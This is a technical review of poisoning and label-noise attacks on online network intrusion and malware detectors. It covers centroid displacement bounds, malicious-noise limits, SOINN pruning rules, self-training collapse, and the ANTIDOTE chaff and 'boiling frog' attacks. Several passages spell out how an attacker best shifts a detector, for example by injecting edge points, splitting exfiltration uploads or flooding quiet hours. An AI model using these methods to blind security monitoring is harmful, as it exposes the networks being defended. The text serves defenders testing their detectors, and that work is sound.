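Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move the average by choosing x as well as possible. They argue that experiments alone cannot establish security, because security concerns what could happen, not just what happens on average.

Kloft and Laskov's detector treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. It stores the centre c of the normal points and raises an alarm when a new point lies farther from c than a fixed radius r. It learns only from points inside this sphere. The attacker has a malicious point A outside the sphere and wants to move the sphere until it contains A. He can send traffic but cannot alter stored data. They assume that he knows the algorithm and the exact position of the centre, since anyone who can listen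 to the same traffic can calculate nearly the same centre.

They measure his progress by the relative displacement

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

where c₀ is the original centre, cᵢ the centre after i updates, and a the vector of length 1 that points from c₀ towards A. D is thus the number of radii that the centre has moved in the attacker's direction. If A lies at a distance R from the original centre, the detector accepts it once D reaches R/r − 1.

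As a one-dimensional example, suppose the detector measures only upload size. The accounts department's uploads average 4 megabytes, and the detector accepts anything within 16 megabytes of that average, so up to 20 megabytes. The theft of 40 megabytes lies 36 megabytes from the centre, or 2.25 radii, so the intruder needs D = 1.25.

The attacker's best move is always to add a point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of A. A point farther out would trigger an alarm without moving the centre, and one farther in would move the centre less. In the example, he uploads 20 megabytes, then very slightly more, and so on.

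How many such points he needs depends on what the detector forgets. If it averages everything it has ever accepted, starting with n clean points, the k-th injected point moves the centre by r/(n + k). After i points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had obtained this reassuring result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof of it. They then show what happens with a fixed memory of n points. If each accepted point enters the average with weight 1/n, which is the running average above with η = 1/n, every injected point moves the centre by r/n, and

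D = i/n.

For n = 1,000 and D = 3, the attacker needs about 19,086 points against unlimited memory and 3,000 against a fixed one. The theft needs 2,491 uploads against unlimited memory and 1,250 against fixed memory. But an attack that lies 0.18 radii outside the sphere needs 198 points against unlimited memory and 180 against fixed memory, so unlimited memory offers almost no extra protection against attacks close to normal traffic. Unlimited memory also defeats the purpose of incremental learning, because during a steady trend, an average over all past records lags behind by half of the total change.

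Kloft and Laskov also looked at other ways of forgetting. Dropping the oldest point or a random one gives essentially the same linear growth. The centre also moved linearly when the stored point nearest to the new one was dropped, in simulations with 100 stored points and 500 attack points. This rule keeps the stored points diverse, and a cluster of attack points should mostly replace one another, but the attacker gains most by placing each point as far as possible from the stored point it replaces, and more features leave more room to do so. With few features, the rule held up about as well as unlimited memory over the length of the simulation. With many features, and flow-based detectors often use dozens, it was less secure than the plain running average.

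### When the attacker supplies only a share

An attacker rarely has a network to himself. Let ν be the probability that a given training record comes from him, and assume that benign records have their mean at the original centre. With probability ν the next record pushes D up by 1/n. With probability 1 − ν it is benign and, on average, pulls D back by D/n. The expected change is

(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n,

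which reaches zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). The farther the centre has moved, the harder benign traffic pulls it back, so the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 10% of the training data gets at most 0.11 radii. For D = 1 he needs half of it, and for D = 3 three quarters.

For the theft, which has a D of 1.25, the intruder would have to supply 56% of the training data. With 10%, the intruder could raise the largest accepted upload from 20 megabytes to less than 22. It would be better to split the 40 megabytes into two uploads of 20, which pass without any poisoning.

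A longer memory delays an attacker who controls a fixed share of the records, but it does not lower this limit. With n = 1,000 and ν = 10%, the centre covers 90% of the distance to the limit within about 2,560 records, of which 256 are the attacker's. The network with ten million flows a day produces that many records in 22 seconds.

A longer memory does reduce chance fluctuations in the displacement D, which matter because the attacker needs D to be large enough only once. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance implies that, for ν = 10%, D eventually varies around 0.11 with a standard deviation of at most 0.025 if n = 1,000 and at most 0.08 if n = 100. With the shorter memory, an attack at a distance of 0.2 radii could occasionally get through even though the expected displacement stays well below 0.2.

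The calculation depends on several further assumptions:

- The starting centre comes from clean data, and the radius never changes. Kloft and Laskov note that updating the radius would expose it to poisoning too.
- Benign records are independent and always come from the same distribution, so there is no drift. If benign traffic itself moves m radii towards the attack, the limit rises to m + ν/(1 − ν).
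- Each record comes from the attacker with the same probability ν, independently of the others.
- The detector accepts every benign record, even one that lies outside the sphere after the sphere has moved.

The third assumption fails most easily in practice. The attacker's influence depends on their share of the records in memory, not of the day's traffic. If benign traffic falls to 100,000 flows in the quietest hour, an attacker who sends another 100,000 supplies half of that hour's training data, though only about 1% of the day's flows. A cap on each source's share of the training data therefore has to apply over a period no longer than the memory.

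### Stopping when false alarms rise

The assumption that the detector accepts all benign points favours the defender. Once the sphere has moved, some benign points fall outside it and the detector rejects them. They no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker's share of the accepted points rises and the centre moves faster. If the centre moves far enough, the detector learns only from the attacker's points.

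Kloft and Laskov drop the assumption but add a safeguard. The system monitors the false-positive rate, and if it exceeds a limit α, the system restores a safe state of the model. Provided that benign traffic is also symmetric around the centre along the direction of attack, the expected displacement is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With α = 0 this is the earlier limit, and for small α it is only slightly higher.

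| Attacker's share of training data | Limit on D if the detector accepts all benign records | Limit on D with α = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 |

So in theory the safeguard has little downside for the defender, but it is harder to use in practice because someone has to know the false-positive rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data in a cache, for example for 24 hours, and training on it only when there is enough for a reliable estimate. With a 24-hour cache, the detector learns once a day, which is close to batch retraining.

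Real drift also raises the false-positive rate. After a company moves its mail to the cloud, for example, the system would restore the old centre just when it needs a new one. An attacker could cause this by sending harmless but unusual traffic that triggers alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention such attacks but do not analyse them.

### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin. They drew a random sample of 2,950 from 145,069 requests. The malicious points were 69 instances of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. The features were the frequencies of all 16.8 million possible three-byte sequences in a request.

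In the first test the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector stored 250 requests and replaced the nearest one at each update. All 20 exploits eventually passed, after the attacker had replaced between 5 and 88 of the stored requests (2% to 35%). The centre moved linearly, at about half the speed of the theoretical attack on the plain running average. One reason is that the attacker has to find an actual request with the right byte frequencies, which is computationally hard, so Kloft and Laskov approximated the best points by joining pieces of normal requests. Such requests are long, which might make an administrator suspicious, but the server ignores padding placed in the body of an ordinary page request.

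For an attacker with a limited share, they set the radius so that 0.1% of benign requests caused alarms and measured how far each exploit lay outside the sphere. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. By the formula ν = D/(1 + D), the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the training data. They then simulated the two extreme cases with the plain running average:

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
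|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to normal traffic (ALT-N WebAdmin) | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest from normal traffic (IIS 5.0 WebDAV) | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions are very accurate, but the simulation met most of the theory's assumptions. It drew benign requests in random order from one fixed pool, so the traffic didn't drift or vary with the time of day. The tests confirm the algebra on realistic byte patterns, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the predictions would hold on a live network.

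Perhaps the more important finding is that all 20 exploits lay within a fifth of a radius of the sphere. At that distance, unlimited memory hardly helps the detector, and an attacker needs only a modest share of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov consider the required shares a serious obstacle on highly visible sites, where an attacker would need enormous amounts of traffic. But on an internal server that receives 10,000 requests a day, an attacker could reach a 6% share by adding about 640.

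In runs of 10,000 updates with different attacker shares, a false-positive limit of 0.5% was high enough not to interrupt normal operation. On a network with ten million benign flows a day, the system could raise 50,000 false alarms daily before it would stop learning.

### Random and malicious errors in labels

Learning theory has limits for supervised detectors too, and these differ sharply between errors that happen by chance and errors that someone chooses.

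Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied random label errors. A learner has to choose one of N rules, one of which is correct, and each training label is wrong with probability q, independently of all others. Consider a rule that misjudges a share e of the traffic. It disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its expected rate of disagreement is

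e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + e(1 − 2q).

For the correct rule this is q, and for any other rule it is higher as long as q is below one half. Label errors narrow the gap between good and bad rules but do not reverse their order. With enough examples, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is therefore nearly correct. Angluin and Laird's proof implies that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2q))²

examples are enough to get the error below ε with probability 1 − δ.

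For a million candidate rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, a learner that can rely on perfect labels needs 368 examples. At 10% wrong labels the formula gives about 24,000, and at 40% about 382,000. Five analysts who together label 1,000 flows a day would need more than a year to label that many. A detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 records could never use them all at once, so more data would not make random label errors harmless to it.

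The result also requires errors to be independent, and analysts' errors often aren't. If a filter wrongly marks every connection of a new worm as benign, the average error rate may be 1%, but for that worm it is 100%, and no number of examples will correct it. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is generally computationally intractable, and incremental detectors don't attempt it.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary choose the errors. With probability β he replaces a training example with anything he likes, knowing the correct rule and the current state of the learner. They proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε on attacks and on benign traffic unless

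β < ε / (1 + ε).

The proof uses two rules that the adversary makes indistinguishable. Under the first, night logins are attacks and uploads to a certain cloud service are benign. The second reverses these labels. Suppose the first rule is correct and night logins make up a share ε of all genuine attacks. The adversary adds cloud uploads labelled as attacks. Night logins then make up a share (1 − β)ε of the examples labelled as attacks, and cloud uploads make up a share β. If the second rule is correct, the adversary adds night logins instead, and the two shares swap. The adversary treats the benign examples in the same way. When β = (1 − β)ε, the data look the same in both cases, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess makes it miss a share ε of the attacks. Solving for β gives the limit.

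To be right 90% of the time, a detector therefore needs training data with less than 9.1% malicious examples. For errors below 1%, the limit is 0.99%, or about ten bad labels among the 1,000 that the five analysts produce in a day. Equivalently, if a share β of the examples is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β). Kloft and Laskov's limit on displacement has the same form for a similar reason, since genuine data have to balance what the attacker adds. However, their limit is the most an attacker can achieve against one particular detector, while Kearns and Li's is the damage that no learner can rule out, and a poorly designed learner may suffer far more.

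A learner also needs more examples as β approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number grows at least with ε/Δ², where Δ is the distance between β and the limit, so halving that distance can quadruple the data required. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any random error rate below one half, while under malicious noise the error of the result essentially cannot fall below the error rate in the data.

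An attacker who can only send traffic often has no influence over the labels, whereas Kearns and Li's model lets him choose them. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, studied an attacker who may replace each training example with a certain probability but must label every replacement correctly. He can still raise the error on one test example of his choice, such as the theft he is planning, so checking labels is not a complete defence.

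### Trees and deep networks

Kearns and Li's limit applies to every learner, including decision trees and deep networks, but it covers the worst case over all possible kinds of traffic, so the damage on a particular network may be smaller. Kloft and Laskov's results extend to centroid detectors with kernels, which are functions that let a simple sphere represent a complicated boundary in the original features. They don't extend much further, because they depend on the centre being an average that an accepted record can move by at most r/n, whatever the detector has learned before.

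In a Hoeffding tree, bad data changes predictions abruptly. If a leaf holds 500 malicious and 400 benign records, the first 100 planted benign records don't change its prediction, but the next one makes it label all its traffic benign. A formula for gradual displacement doesn't capture these jumps. The important quantity is how close each leaf is to changing its prediction, which engineers can read from its record counts.

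In a deep network, the size of an update depends on the gradient, which varies with the record and the current weights. If the gradient's length never exceeds G and the learning rate is η, then i updates move the weights by at most ηGi, a linear limit much like i/n. But it is hard to work out from this limit which flows will now pass, because a small change in the weights may flip many verdicts and a large change may flip none. Benign records may not reverse the change either, because they correct the network only where they resemble the flows that the attacker cares about. A backdoor pattern that never occurs in benign traffic can therefore persist while accuracy on everything else stays high. A replay buffer also makes the attacker's share harder to calculate, because it repeats planted records.

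*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) works toward guarantees for online learners in general, against an attacker who watches the whole learning process and adapts each corruption to it. For the neural detectors in use today, engineers still have to measure the effect of bad data by poisoning a copy of the model.

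## Testing the detector against accidental noise

Random errors are the best place to start measuring how bad data affects a detector, because they occur on every network and testing their effect requires no guesses about an attacker. The result is also a baseline for judging poisoning attacks, since an attack on 1% of the records only matters if it does more damage than random errors in 1% of them.

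### A test without an attacker

The test needs a recorded stream with trusted labels, in its original order. Engineers start two copies of the detector from the same snapshot. One copy, the control, learns from the stream as recorded, and the other learns from a noisy version. They score both copies against the trusted labels, because scoring against corrupted labels would count correct verdicts as errors.

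*Establishment of Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2022), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes three kinds of label error. In uniform noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong. In class-dependent noise, the error rate differs between classes, as when hurried analysts mark attacks as benign more often than the reverse. In instance-dependent noise, the error rate also depends on the individual record, as with medical images that specialists disagree about. Uniform noise is the easiest to simulate and probably the least realistic. Engineers can simulate instance-dependent noise by flipping the labels of flows close to the detector's decision boundary, or of every connection made by one worm. Even a detector designed to handle wrong labels, such as the noise-aware few-shot detector NAFN, needs to be tested with all three kinds.

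The error rate alone is a poor measure of how hard a test is. On a network with ten million benign flows and 1,000 attack flows a day, uniform noise of 1% mislabels 100,000 benign flows as attacks and leaves 990 attacks correctly labelled, so 99% of the "attack" examples are wrong. Attacks are the majority in the smart-home dataset IoTID20, for which *AHGA-SA*, a study of feature selection, counts 585,710 attack flows and 40,073 normal ones. There the same 1% leaves the attack class almost clean but makes 13% of the "normal" examples wrong. Engineers should therefore record the number of flips in each class.

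Testers can corrupt features by dropping packets from the recording at random and recomputing the flow records. Byte counts, packet counts and durations then change together, as they would behind an overloaded sensor. Adding separate random numbers to each feature is simpler but can produce impossible flows, such as one with more packets than bytes. Corrupted features can cause wrong verdicts even when the detector doesn't learn from them, so another copy of the detector should classify the corrupted flows with its updates switched off.

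To test the effect of a short legitimate surge, engineers insert an hour of traffic from a real data migration, correctly labelled benign, and then let the ordinary stream continue. Soon afterwards they add a few attacks that resemble the migration, such as the theft of 40 megabytes of data, because a detector is most likely to miss them when it has just learned that large uploads are normal.

For each disturbance, they record four results:

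- False alarms: the share of benign flows that the detector flags, and the number per day.
- Missed attacks: the share of attack flows that it passes, separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide the loss of a rare one.
- False drift signals: drift alarms that do not occur in the control run.
- Recovery time: the number of records between the end of the disturbance and the moment when both error rates are back within a set margin of the control's.

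After noise shifts a running average with learning rate η, it takes about 2.3/η ordinary records (2,300 for η = 0.001) to undo 90% of the shift. A Hoeffding tree that has made a permanent split on bad data may never recover.

One run isn't enough to test a detector, because scores can vary between runs. In *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (2025), the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree had an average F1 of 0.909 and a best run of 0.990, and its worst run was on imbalanced data. Engineers also need to know the score a detector would get by giving every flow the same answer, which can be high on imbalanced data.

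### Label errors that look like drift

Suppose a detector has classified 10,000 flows with an error rate of 2%, and DDM is monitoring it. A labelling tool then starts to get 2% of the labels wrong at random. The detector is as good as before, but its measured error rate on new flows rises to

0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.92%.

DDM issues a warning after about 800 more flows and signals drift after about 1,700. The system then discards a sound model and trains a new one on the 900 or so records since the warning, all labelled by the faulty tool. An attacker could also cause such an alarm deliberately.

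Drift detectors that monitor anomaly scores don't react to wrong labels, but corrupted features and legitimate surges can still set them off.

### Networks that grow new nodes

A self-organising incremental neural network (SOINN) consists of nodes, each representing a typical record, and connections between similar nodes. Noise can change this structure as well as the model's numerical values. *A Novel Malware Detection System Based On Machine Learning and Binary Visualization* (2019), which applies a SOINN to images of program files, describes the basic update for each new record. The network first finds the two nodes closest to the record. If the record is too far from them, it becomes a new node. Otherwise the network connects the two nodes, or renews their existing connection. The network deletes connections that go too long without renewal.

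A corrupted record far from everything else therefore becomes a node of its own. SOINNs deal with this by forgetting. SOINN+, from Wiwatcharakoses and Berrar, in *Self-Organizing Incremental Neural Networks for Continual Learning*, learns to remove irrelevant nodes and connections. Foresti (2021), in *A Continuous Learning Approach for Real-Time Network Intrusion Detection*, introduced SF-SOINN ("soft-forgetting"), which estimates how useful each node is. Ejeh, Foresti and colleagues, in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Docker Containers*, give the formula as

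U = WT / IT,

where WT is the number of times the node has been the closest one to a new record, and IT is the number of rounds since it last was. The network removes a node when U falls below a set value.

If that value is 0.01, a node that has won only once disappears after 100 rounds. A node that won 5,000 times during a data migration lasts another 500,000 rounds, or 72 minutes on a network with ten million flows a day. This rule removes legitimate surges slowly and random errors quickly, but it removes the first trace of a rare attack as quickly as a random error.

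SF-SOINN uses a fixed similarity threshold to decide whether a record is "too far" from the existing nodes. Its successor SR-SOINN ("self-regulating") calculates the threshold from the data as

thr = μ + kσ,

where μ is the recent average distance between nodes, σ is the standard deviation of those distances and k sets the sensitivity. Scattered points therefore move the threshold itself. Suppose the distances average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and k = 1.5, so the threshold is 1.3. If corrupted records then make 5% of the distances equal to 5, the average rises to 1.2, the standard deviation to 0.89 and the threshold to about 2.5. A new kind of traffic at a distance of 2 would previously have got its own node. Now it merges with an existing node and takes on that node's label.

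Wrong labels can also make SR-SOINN delete good nodes, because it removes nodes whose records have mixed labels, as measured by entropy. A node with only benign records has an entropy of 0 if they are all labelled correctly, but 0.47 bits if 10% are mislabelled. With a strict entropy limit, the network would delete that node.

### SA-SOINN

SA-SOINN ("self-adaptive") tries to combine the two designs. Ejeh, Foresti and colleagues (2026), in *SA-SOINN*, describe a controller that keeps a window of recent distances between each record and its nearest node. If their standard deviation is below a limit, the network enters an adaptive mode, with a threshold of μ + 1.5σ, high learning rates and frequent pruning. Otherwise it enters a stabilised mode, with a threshold proportional to the median distance, lower learning rates and slow pruning. (Another passage in the paper assigns the two modes the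 other way round.)

This should work well against scattered points, because they raise the standard deviation and trigger the stabilised mode, where a few outliers hardly change the median. A legitimate surge of thousands of nearly identical transfers could have the opposite effect. The transfers all lie close to one node, so the standard deviation falls, and the network switches to fast learning and frequent pruning when the traffic is least typical. This follows from the printed algorithm, but Ejeh and colleagues did not test it.

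They compared the three networks and a conventional neural network (a CNN), allowing each a single pass over the training data:

| Model | NSL-KDD: accuracy | NSL-KDD: F1 | CICIDS2017: accuracy | CICIDS2017: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-SOINN | 66.2% | 62.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SR-SOINN | 64.0% | 67.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| SA-SOINN | 72.8% | 72.1% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| CNN | 59.3% | 53.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

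SA-SOINN did best on NSL-KDD, where it also beat a CNN trained for 20 passes (F1 of 69.3%). On CICIDS2017 it did worse than both SF-SOINN and the CNN. Ejeh and colleagues attribute SF-SOINN's 99.7% to overfitting, but they measured it on a held-out fifth of the data. The data is probably easy to classify, since they used only one afternoon of CICIDS2017, with a single kind of attack, and the CNN reached 99.2% in 16 seconds.

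SR-SOINN's 56.7% is no better than the score a detector would get by calling every flow an attack. Attacks make up 56.7% of the public file (128,027 of 225,745 flows), so SR-SOINN may have done this. Ejeh and colleagues put the share of attacks at about 75%, in which case calling every flow an attack would have scored higher than SR-SOINN.

SA-SOINN's precision of 99.9% is also odd. A detector that labels every flow either "attack" or "normal", with accuracy and recall both at 95.1%, could not reach that precision at either of these attack shares. Perhaps about one flow in twenty ended up in a third category, such as the "noise clusters" that SR-SOINN excludes from classification. A noise test should count such flows separately, because someone still has to decide what to do with them.

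Ejeh and colleagues attribute SR-SOINN's low score to its sensitivity to wrong labels, but they added no noise to the data and so did not measure that sensitivity. They also switched learning off during testing and did not present the data in time order. They write that time-ordered tests with drift and comparisons with established methods for handling drift still need to be done.

### Random errors in five stream learners

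In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) came closer to a real noise test. They trained five learners on IoTID20: a Hoeffding tree, a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, Adaptive Random Forest, and two other tree ensembles (Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches). They chose at random which records to change and how to change them, so their disturbances resemble accidental noise, although they call them poisoning attacks.

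In one series, they replaced the labels of selected training records with a different class. In the other, they kept the labels and shifted every feature by a random amount of up to 10% of that feature's range. If uploads range from 0 to 400 megabytes, the shift can reach 40 megabytes, so the record of a small page request can end up showing an upload the size of the theft.

They also tested a defence, adversarial training, which adds a second copy of each training batch, corrupted by the same method, and trains on both. The F1 scores with flipped labels were:

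| Learner | Undefended: 0% flipped | 40% | 100% | Defended: 0% flipped | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.778 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.914 | 0.860 | 0.006 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.006 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.911 | 0.259 | 0.006 | 0.550 | 0.409 | 0.661 |
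| Streaming Random Patches | 0.911 | 0.391 | 0.049 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.904 |

Making 40% of the labels wrong barely affects the two single trees, apparently because they learned only which class was more common, even from clean data. A detector that always names the larger class has accuracy a, where a is that class's share of the test data. Its precision is a for the larger class and 0 for the other, so its average precision weighted by class size is a², and its weighted F1 is 2a²/(1 + a). With a of about 0.942, precision is 0.888 and F1 is 0.914. Both trees and Adaptive Random Forest have exactly these scores on clean data, so Adaptive Random Forest apparently learned nothing more than the trees did.

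This is an inference from averages, but other figures in the paper support it. Attacks make up 93.6% of the full dataset, and a small test sample could easily contain 94.2%. The drift alarms are stronger evidence. Detectors that always predict the same class make the same mistakes at the same points in the stream, so a drift detector that monitors their errors should raise the same number of alarms for each. Fourteen of the 60 printed results, across four learners, have exactly the scores above, and EDDM raised 13 alarms for each. Another nine have the scores of a detector that always predicts the smaller class, with an accuracy of 0.058, and EDDM raised ten alarms for each.

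Since most of the flows are attacks, a detector that always predicts the more common class flags everything, so all benign traffic causes false alarms. It also appears robust because its predictions don't change until the more common label does. After 40% of the labels are flipped, "attack" is still more common, at 59%. Once more than half are flipped, "normal" becomes more common and accuracy falls from 0.942 to 0.058.

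Leveraging Bagging did learn something from the clean data, but flipping 40% of the labels cut its accuracy from 90% to 19%, far worse than guessing. This is surprising because, with enough examples, random errors in fewer than half of the labels should not reverse what a model learns. The ensemble may have kept replacing its trees, so that its predictions followed the few latest labels, but Nwokoye and colleagues do not examine the cause.

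Feature noise generally did less harm. Leveraging Bagging's F1 fell from 0.909 to 0.709 when 40% of records were noisy, but rose to 0.937 when all were. Adaptive Random Forest improved from 0.914 to 0.980 with 40% noisy records. Even without corruption, Streaming Random Patches had an accuracy of 0.936 in one series and 0.942 in the other. Because the results vary so erratically, the experiments should be repeated, which Nwokoye and colleagues leave to future work.

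### A defence that may restore the labels

Against flipped labels, the defence did best when every label was wrong, with an F1 of 0.904 for Streaming Random Patches. This is likely because flipping a label twice restores it, which works only if there are two classes. *A Multi-Layer Classification Approach for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* says that IoTID20 has one set of labels that separates attacks from normal traffic and another that names the type of attack. Nwokoye and colleagues do not specify which they used, but the accuracies from always giving one answer and always giving the other, 0.942 and 0.058, add up to 1, so there can't be a third class.

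Nwokoye and colleagues write that the defence creates its copy after the batch has been corrupted, using the same method that corrupted it. The copy would therefore contain correct labels if every label in the batch is wrong, but would add wrong ones if every label is right. That would explain why the defence reduced the F1 of Streaming Random Patches from 0.911 to 0.124 on clean data. This is also an inference, and it doesn't explain everything, since Adaptive Random Forest still scored 0.006 with the defence when all labels were flipped. Real labelling errors rarely approach 100%, and at 0% and 40% the defence usually made the results worse.

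The defence makes more sense against feature noise, because the extra copies keep their correct labels. With 40% noisy records, it raised Leveraging Bagging's F1 from 0.709 to 0.921, but it lowered Adaptive Random Forest's from 0.980 to 0.914, the score a detector would get by always giving the same answer.

The drift alarms could not be used to identify corrupted data. Without any corruption, EDDM raised 13 alarms for three of the learners in both series. For Leveraging Bagging, it raised none on clean data, 15 with 40% flipped labels and 24 with 40% noisy features. Only one of those 24 coincided with a corrupted record, although chance alone would give about ten. With all labels flipped, no alarm coincided with a corrupted record, which is impossible if EDDM was monitoring the corrupted stream. It probably monitored separate test data, in which case the comparison can't show what caused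 an alarm. Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating drift as proof of poisoning.

### When a detector learns from its own mistakes

Random label errors usually stop when someone repairs the labelling tool. But a detector that trains on pseudo-labels can keep making errors without any outside cause, because each theft it misses makes the next one look more ordinary. Researchers call this self-poisoning.

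The best measurements come from malware detection. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself without human labels. When later researchers tested it with a realistic ratio of benign to malicious apps, its performance suddenly collapsed. An improved version still deteriorated quickly when it relied on pseudo-labels alone.

Alam and colleagues tested several self-training methods, and their own method ADAPT, on five malware datasets. This table gives the average F1 over the test period:

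| Dataset | Random forest, never updated | Adaptive Random Forest, own labels | XGBoost, never updated | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 33.2% | 34.0% | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| APIGraph (Android) | 46.8% | 61.1% | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 96.3% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| EMBER (Windows) | 86.3% | 69.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
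| PDF files | 98.0% | 29.7% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Adaptive Random Forest, learning from its own labels, did much better on APIGraph than an ordinary random forest that never changed. But it flagged 91.8% of the benign files in EMBER and missed 80% of the malware among the PDF files. Self-poisoning can therefore push a detector towards labelling files as malicious or as benign. The EMBER result also depends heavily on the settings, which Alam and colleagues tuned on BODMAS and reused unchanged.

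ADAPT updates once a month and limits self-poisoning partly by setting a different confidence threshold for each class. After tuning on APIGraph, it required a benign probability of at least 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model, to give a file the pseudo-label "benign", but a malware probability of only 0.63 to 0.70 to label it "malware". Malware authors have a reason to imitate benign files and nobody has a reason to do the reverse, so wrongly labeling a doubtful file "benign" is the more dangerous mistake. If a detector with these thresholds gave the theft of 40 megabytes a 30% probability of being an attack, it would leave the flow unlabeled and not train on it.

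The thresholds also adjust to each month's data:

τ_new = λμ + (1 − λ)τ,

where τ is the threshold set in tuning, μ is the model's average confidence in that class this month, and λ controls the speed of adjustment. If τ = 0.97, μ = 0.90 and λ = 0.5, the new threshold is 0.935. This keeps some pseudo-labels coming when drift makes the model less certain, but it also admits more doubtful ones.

ADAPT then creates training examples by replacing some features of a file with values from other files of the same class. It keeps an example only if the current model still gives it the original label. It also uses mixup, which blends two examples and their labels, to discourage the model from being overconfident. For instance, a blend of 70% benign and 30% malicious gets the label 0.3. Each update also includes the original, human-labelled training data.

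Removing these parts one at a time had different effects on different models. Over the first six months of APIGraph, a neural network with the full method missed 21.4% of malware. It missed 27.8% without mixup and 25.1% with one fixed threshold for both classes. For XGBoost, neither change raised the share of missed malware by more than one percentage point. The original training data mattered over longer periods. When ADAPT ran without it, XGBoost's F1 on APIGraph averaged 61.2%, lower than the 66.5% it achieved with no updates.

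Even the full method accumulates errors. On APIGraph, it mislabeled more and more benign apps as malware, especially after four years, and updates raised XGBoost's false-positive rate from 0.97% to 2.26%. Alam and colleagues did not test deliberate poisoning, which they consider an open problem, and they leave intrusion detection to future work. The thresholds would need particular care there because they suit malware that changes faster than benign software. On many networks benign traffic changes constantly, so a low threshold for "attack" could teach the detector to flag every new program.

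Gu, Howells and Yuan applied pseudo-labels to network streams, with several models that jointly label flows. Their system removes weaker models and refers difficult records to an expert. Several models are safer than one if they make different mistakes, but models with the same blind spot will give the same wrong label.

To test for self-poisoning, engineers can give the detector wrong labels for one simulated day, then let it keep learning from its own pseudo-labels and compare it with a copy that no longer updates. If the updating detector keeps getting worse after the wrong labels stop, it is poisoning itself and will not recover on its own.

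A few human labels may help more than a better pseudo-labelling method. On Drebin, XGBoost reached an F1 of 81.3% when analysts labelled the 50 apps with the least certain predictions each month, while ADAPT reached 57.1% without new human labels. Combining the two raised F1 only to 81.7%.

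## Testing the detector against poisoned updates

The two-copy test for random errors also works for poisoning if one copy's stream contains an attacker's planted records. Planting them should require only the access a real attacker could have, which may be to the traffic alone or also to the labels or the stored data. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of manipulated malicious records that the detector passes as benign, because a careful attacker leaves the other scores almost unchanged. Testers should measure this rate on both copies, since some manipulated records would get past even a detector that had never learned from a poisoned update, and only the difference between the copies is due to poisoning. Some published experiments omit this comparison, and including it changes how their results look.

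### Slowly growing traffic

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) ran the best-known early test on network traffic. They attacked a detector that monitored traffic volume on the links of Abilene, a US research backbone. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the volumes normally vary together, and raised an alarm when too much of a new measurement lay outside those directions. A denial-of-service flood normally stands out because it adds traffic to every link on its route.

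To hide a flood, the attacker first sends varying amounts of useless extra traffic ("chaff") along the same route. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which traffic varies most. If the attacker sends nothing in half of the measurement periods and an amount 2c in the other half, independently of the ordinary traffic, he adds c to the average volume and c² to the variance. Doubling the chaff therefore quadruples the variance it adds. With enough chaff, one of the directions the detector treats as normal turns towards the attacked route, and the flood then looks like ordinary variation.

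Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of the floods. It missed 28% when an attacker who could see only the link where his traffic entered raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% during one week of training. An attacker could also spread the poisoning over several weekly retrainings, a method known as "boiling frog". Each week he adds slightly more chaff than the week before, after the detector has learned to accept the earlier amount. With growth of 5% a week, the detector missed about half of the floods after three weeks.

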